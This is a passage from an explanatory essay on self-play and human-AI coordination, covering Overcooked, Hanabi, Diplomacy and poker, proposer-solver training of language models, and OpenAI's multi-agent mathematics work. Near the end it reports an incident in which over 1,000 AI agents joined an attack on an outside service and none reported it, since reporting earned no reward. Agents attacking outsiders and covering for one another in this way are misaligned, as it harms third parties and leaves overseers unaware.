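Researchers outside Brown's group made a similar argument before his 2022 thread, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). They point out that an opponent's mistake can only help a program in a two-player zero-sum game, but in a cooperative game the program relies on its partner to play correctly, so the partner's mistake hurts them both. In their example, a program passes up a safer option for a plan that earns 8 points with its partner's help, and the partner's mistake leaves them with 1. This problem would exist even if there were only one sensible convention.

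They tested the argument in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver as many servings as they can. For each of five kitchens, they trained some programs by self-play and another alongside a model that imitated people, which was built from roughly 16 recorded games. Sixty people then played, each with one type of program. The program trained with the human model scored higher than the self-play programs in three kitchens and about the same as the better self-play program in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play programs had usually learned to play with everyone going around in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

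The difference was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people adapted to the self-play programs, which the simulated humans could not do. They also consider whether training with the imitation model helped only because the model behaves erratically and so prepared the program for more situations. They think this is unlikely, but acknowledge that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

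Some later work supports that possibility. A developer can generate many different conventions and train a program to cope with all of them, instead of recording human ones. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four programs with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, the program built on diverse conventions, beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). It may be feasible to cover most of what people do in one small kitchen, but Diplomacy has far more conventions.

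Hanabi is a harder cooperative game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they must play the cards in order using a limited number of hints about color or rank. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that their newest card was safe to play. This works well between copies of the same program, but no human partner would guess what the hint meant.

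Hu, Wu and colleagues, including Brown, applied the human-play penalty to two-player Hanabi in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), using about 240,000 online games. They paired 56 volunteers of mixed ability with strangers. The volunteers averaged 14.5 out of 25 points with human experts, 16.7 with a best response to plain imitation, and 17.2 with the new program. The difference between the two programs was well within the margin of error. When experts played repeatedly with both programs, they averaged 22.2 with the new one and 21.2 with the other (p = 0.097).

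Hu and colleagues did not test a pure self-play program with people, so their experiment shows that human data can produce a good Hanabi partner but not how badly self-play would have done. They note that methods without human data score around 16 with an imitation of human players, while their own two programs score around 23. But scores with a simulated partner may not carry over to people. The best response to plain imitation scored 23.2 with the imitation model it had trained with, but only 16.7 with the volunteers. DORA's matches against SearchBot and DipNet also used stand-ins for people, so its 50 games in the human tournament are more valuable than their small number suggests.

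A written instruction can also select a convention, in place of records of human play. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023), an instruction steered training toward one of several strategies, and people coordinated much better with the programs when they knew the instruction. Hanabi with unfamiliar partners was still difficult when *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) called for methods that make better use of limited human data.

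### Why poker was different

Pluribus, the six-player poker program, also learned by self-play without human games. Training took little compute, 12,400 core hours over eight days according to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus then came out ahead over 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, who played five at a time. As in DORA's tournament, a single self-taught program played at a table of people, but Pluribus beat top professionals while DORA was about average.

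In a note to the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that self-play may have worked better in multiplayer poker than in Diplomacy because poker leaves little room for cooperation. Players can't combine their cards, and the rules forbid them to team up. Confusing bets probably help Pluribus by making its opponents play worse, but in Diplomacy, DORA loses a possible ally when its moves confuse another player.

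The room for cooperation explains the results better than the number of players does, since self-play programs had trouble with people even in two-player Overcooked. But poker and Diplomacy also differ in game length and the number of possible actions, and none of these experiments changed only the room for cooperation. An experiment could do that by forbidding players in no-press Diplomacy from supporting each other's units, keeping the other rules, and testing whether a program like DORA then beats people.

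## What the argument implies for training language models

### The missing third stage

DeepMind built AlphaGo in three stages. A network first learned from human games of Go, which made it strong but not superhuman. DeepMind then had the program search through possible continuations before each move, and it became much stronger. Finally, it learned from games against itself and went far beyond human ability.

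Language models have equivalents of the first two stages. Developers train them on large parts of the internet, and reasoning models spend extra computation thinking before they answer. A table in *Lecture 06*, sha-huang's notes on Brown's Berkeley lecture, compares the two histories. The language-model entry for self-play is "don't have that piece yet".

Brown told Latent Space that many people, by analogy with Go, see self-play as the next step toward superintelligence, and perhaps the last one needed. He finds the analogy tempting too, and his only objection is that self-play will be harder with language models than it was in Go.

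Brown illustrates the difficulty with mathematics, where a developer who wants self-play has to invent a game. In one obvious game, a proposer sets problems and a solver answers them, often with one model in both roles. If the proposer is rewarded whenever the solver fails, it can keep setting problems that involve multiplying 30-digit numbers. These were very hard for models in 2025, but a model that mastered them would have learned little that was useful.

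Brown offers this as an example of trouble outside two-player zero-sum games, but he also says the proposer and solver play something like a two-player zero-sum game. The minimax theorem then applies, but it guarantees nothing useful. If every solver has some question it never answers correctly, no solver can guarantee a success rate above zero. An untrained solver also guarantees zero, so every solver is a minimax strategy.

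Checking the answers wouldn't help, since any computer can multiply 30-digit numbers exactly. The game gives no reason to prefer one hard problem over another. Brown had no replacement objective in 2025.

Eric Jang, who has worked on robot learning at Google and recently rebuilt an AlphaGo-style program, described a separate obstacle on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2026. AlphaGo's search chooses better moves than the network alone, and training teaches the network to match those choices, so the program gets a correction at every move. Language models usually learn instead from the outcome of a whole attempt.

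Jang imagines two equally good programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each, where one wins 51 games because it happened to find a single better move. A program that copies the winner's moves learns one useful move among thousands it would have made anyway. Searching move by move is hard in language because there are so many possible continuations that a search almost never visits the same one twice. It is also hard to judge halfway through whether a line of thought will succeed.

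Jang's obstacle would remain in a two-player zero-sum game played in language, such as a debate with a clear winner. He doesn't regard the obstacle as permanent either, since he thinks some form of search may return.

### Choosing problems worth solving

One fix is to stop rewarding the proposer for impossible problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models write short Python tasks and solve them, with a Python interpreter checking the answers. The proposer received a larger reward for harder tasks but nothing for tasks that the solver always or never got right. *WIST* (2026) instead bases the reward on p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, so the reward is highest for problems that the solver gets right half the time. The expression falls to zero when the solver always or never succeeds.

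Problems of medium difficulty suit the way these models learn. The training method compares several answers to the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If every answer is equally good or bad, the model learns nothing. Patel put this in terms of information in his conversation with Jang. Finding out whether an answer is right gives the most information, one bit, when the chance of success is 50%. When the chance is one in a thousand, it gives about 0.01 bits.

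But the proposer can earn this reward with multiplication problems too. It only has to choose numbers long enough that the solver fails half the time, then add digits as the solver improves. The solver keeps learning, but it still doesn't learn anything very useful.

Other schemes tie the problems to material from outside the language model. In *WIST*, the proposer writes questions about a web document, and the solver must answer them without seeing the document. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies self-play to optimization problems. The proposer writes each problem in three forms: a description in words, a mathematical model, and code that calls a conventional optimization program. The solver sees only the description and must reconstruct the mathematical model and the code.

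In both cases, a person has narrowed the subject in advance. A proposer that must base its questions on a chemistry page can still generate dull ones, but it can't generate only multiplication problems throughout training.

Outside material also helps keep the answers correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used none in *R-Zero* and treated the solver's most frequent answer as correct. The accuracy of these answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds as the problems got harder. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), the proposer builds its questions from a graph of known facts. The questions became harder during training, while the share of valid ones rose.

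The solver's reward in that experiment nevertheless fell late in training, partly because the questions had become harder. A self-play score can therefore fall while the model improves, so developers need a fixed outside test to tell whether it is improving.

A developer can also filter problems before the solver trains on them. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) describes a gate that admits or rejects each proposed problem. The gate separates the decision about what the solver should learn from the reward that encourages the proposer to make problems hard, but this doesn't settle which problems the gate should admit.

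*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) most directly answers the question Brown left open. Its objective is to solve as many problems as possible from a fixed set of hard ones. One language model takes three roles: a conjecturer looks at the unsolved problems and sets subproblems, a guide judges whether these would help, and a solver attempts them. The main experiment generated over 6 billion tokens and went through the target problems more than 230 times.

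In some versions of the experiment, the conjecturer collapsed into generating degenerate problems that did not help the solver. The solver can contribute to such a collapse if it starts giving the same answer on every attempt. Each problem then has a success rate of either 0 or 1, so the conjecturer can no longer use success rates to identify problems the solver can almost solve.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta (2025) describe a related problem in *Language Self-Play for Data-Free Training*. They used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and their challenger was trained to write instructions on which the solver would score badly. This could degenerate into adversarial nonsense, so they added the model's own rating of the quality of each exchange. The resulting model did about as well as one trained on instructions from an existing dataset. Collapse is now a familiar problem, and *Preventing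 Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) and *R-Diverse* (2026) both address versions of it.

All of these schemes begin with a pretrained language model, which has already learned from a great deal of human text. The "zero" in some of their names refers to later training without human-written problems. A guide can probably recognize a useful subproblem only because it has seen so much human mathematics. None of the schemes is comparable to DORA, which learned Diplomacy without human games, and their successes do not contradict Brown's view that human data matters.

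### When language models play each other

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested a case closer to Diplomacy in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. In their game, two players bargain over a few items that they value differently. Changing the scoring makes the game cooperative, competitive or a mixture. The researchers had GPT-3.5 play against itself, trained it on the games that went best, and repeated the process.

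Scores in self-play rose 14- to 17-fold. With human partners, the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as much as the original model. This clear success outside the zero-sum case is hard to reconcile with any claim that self-play can't improve play with people.

The size of the gains may be misleading, though, because a score can rise 14-fold only if it starts very low, and the model may mostly have learned to complete a valid deal. The gain with people was also much smaller than the gain with copies of the model, as one would expect from Brown's argument. GPT-3.5 could already negotiate in English, and a few rounds of training on its own better games were unlikely to change that.

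In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on simple two-player zero-sum games, aiming to improve its performance on other tasks. Training on Kuhn poker alone, a toy version with three cards, improved its results by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. The minimax guarantee covers only the poker, so gains on other tasks depend on whether habits learned from the game, such as working through cases, carry over.

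If skills learned in games transfer to other tasks, it may be enough to train on games with clear winners, without an objective that captures everything worth learning. Jang makes a similar argument about automating research. He suggests that AI systems could practice on quick, checkable projects, such as building a better Go program, then apply their skills to drug discovery. His evidence is that DeepMind's researchers worked on games before they built good language models.

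Jang calls this argument non-rigorous, and Patel replied that a background in games might equally have held Google back. It is still the best case against Brown's pessimism, because on this argument Brown is right about the guarantee but the guarantee doesn't matter much. *SPIRAL* reports a modest gain in a small model, which supports the argument. Much depends on whether the gains continue with more training and larger models, or stop once the model has learned a few general habits.

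General language models can now play Diplomacy too. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets them play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. A 24-billion-parameter model could reliably finish games, and larger models played better. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model for the version without messages and, using 1.5% as much data as Cicero, reported better results than Cicero's.

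In these tests, programs played each other, whereas Cicero's league games were against people. A program's score can depend heavily on the other players, as DORA's did. Many games between general language models and strong human players would be a good test of Brown's newer view that large models learn on their own to understand other agents.

### Human data and AI civilizations

Brown thinks billions of AIs could achieve far more than current models can by cooperating, competing and building on earlier work. He told Latent Space that today's models are like cavemen. People in the Stone Age had the same anatomy as people now, and he attributes the difference in what they can do to thousands of years in which billions of humans interacted in these ways.

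Such a civilization would consist largely of programs learning from other programs, which may seem to conflict with Brown's doubts about self-play. His conversation with Chaubard, published by The Transcript Desk, suggests how he might reconcile the two. Chaubard asked how a model that had seen only bubble sort, a slow way of putting a list in order, could discover the much faster merge sort. Brown answered that the model needs only some chance of stumbling on the better method, because anyone can then see that the list was sorted faster.

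He thinks human civilization developed in much the same way. People banged rocks together for a long time, and when somebody made fire, it was easy to tell that it was important. Human data speeds up the process by directing the search toward promising ideas.

In these examples, testing ideas against the outside world shows which ones are good. The proposer in the multiplication example has no such test and is rewarded just because another program failed. Brown's hopes for AI civilizations are therefore compatible with his doubts about self-play if the AIs start with human knowledge and can check their ideas against something other than each other.

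Training tasks don't always need an exact check. Brown told Latent Space that OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes research reports, does very well even though there is no simple way to verify that a report is good. He considers this proof that models can succeed at such tasks. Deep Research's success doesn't show that models could keep improving by setting and grading such tasks themselves.

His view about modelling other agents probably depends on human data too. A model trained on text in which millions of people discuss each other's motives has plenty of material for learning how people think, whereas DORA had only copies of itself to learn from.

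OpenAI's work on teams of agents avoids much of this difficulty. Brown described it on Patel's podcast in September 2026, and 林 (2026) translated and summarized the conversation in Chinese in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%*. The agents train together in shared environments and learn to cooperate. Each can insert a message into another's context at any time, and they developed ways of organizing themselves, including something like middle managers. The developers gave them some initial guidance on how to communicate sensibly, and the models had already learned about human organizations from text.

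Each agent's partners are copies with the same goal, so this is close to the purely cooperative case that Brown exempted from his argument in 2021.

However, agents that work well together can still pursue the wrong goal. According to 林, Patel asked about an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which more than 1,000 agents joined an attack on an outside service and none of them reported it. Brown blamed a misaligned model. He did not find the agents' silence surprising, because reporting the others would have earned an agent no reward and interfered with getting one.

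### The mathematics results of 2026

Brown said in June 2025, before AI solved major open problems in 2026, that language models had nothing like the superhuman strength of Go programs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Patel (2026), interviewing Brown in *Noam Brown*, put the effort at 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens and 88 hours, and estimated that one person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to get through as much.

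Brown described using many agents as a way to do more thinking in parallel when a single agent would take too long. That belongs to AlphaGo's second stage, using more computation when answering, so it does not show that language models have reached the third. According to 林, Brown would not give the multi-agent system even 10% of the credit and said the success came mainly from a very strong general-purpose model.

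The measured gains Brown cited are also modest. On some tasks, four agents finish twice as fast as one at twice the total cost, and 16 agents are slightly less efficient. OpenAI had not tried the Navier–Stokes problem with a single agent, and he said it would be very hard to find out how much 10,000 agents add over 1,000.

Self-play during training could have contributed to the general model's strength, but Brown's explanation gives no reason to assume it did. The same is true of OpenAI's earlier gold-level result on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Brown worked on with two colleagues. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes their approach as general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without formal verification tools. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good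 answers, doesn't have to involve self-play.

The results weaken one assumption behind the analogy, that language models need self-play to surpass human experts. According to Brown, a model trained on human data and given an enormous amount of computation solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. Self-play might still make such models better or cheaper to train, but it no longer looks necessary for them to surpass people in mathematics.
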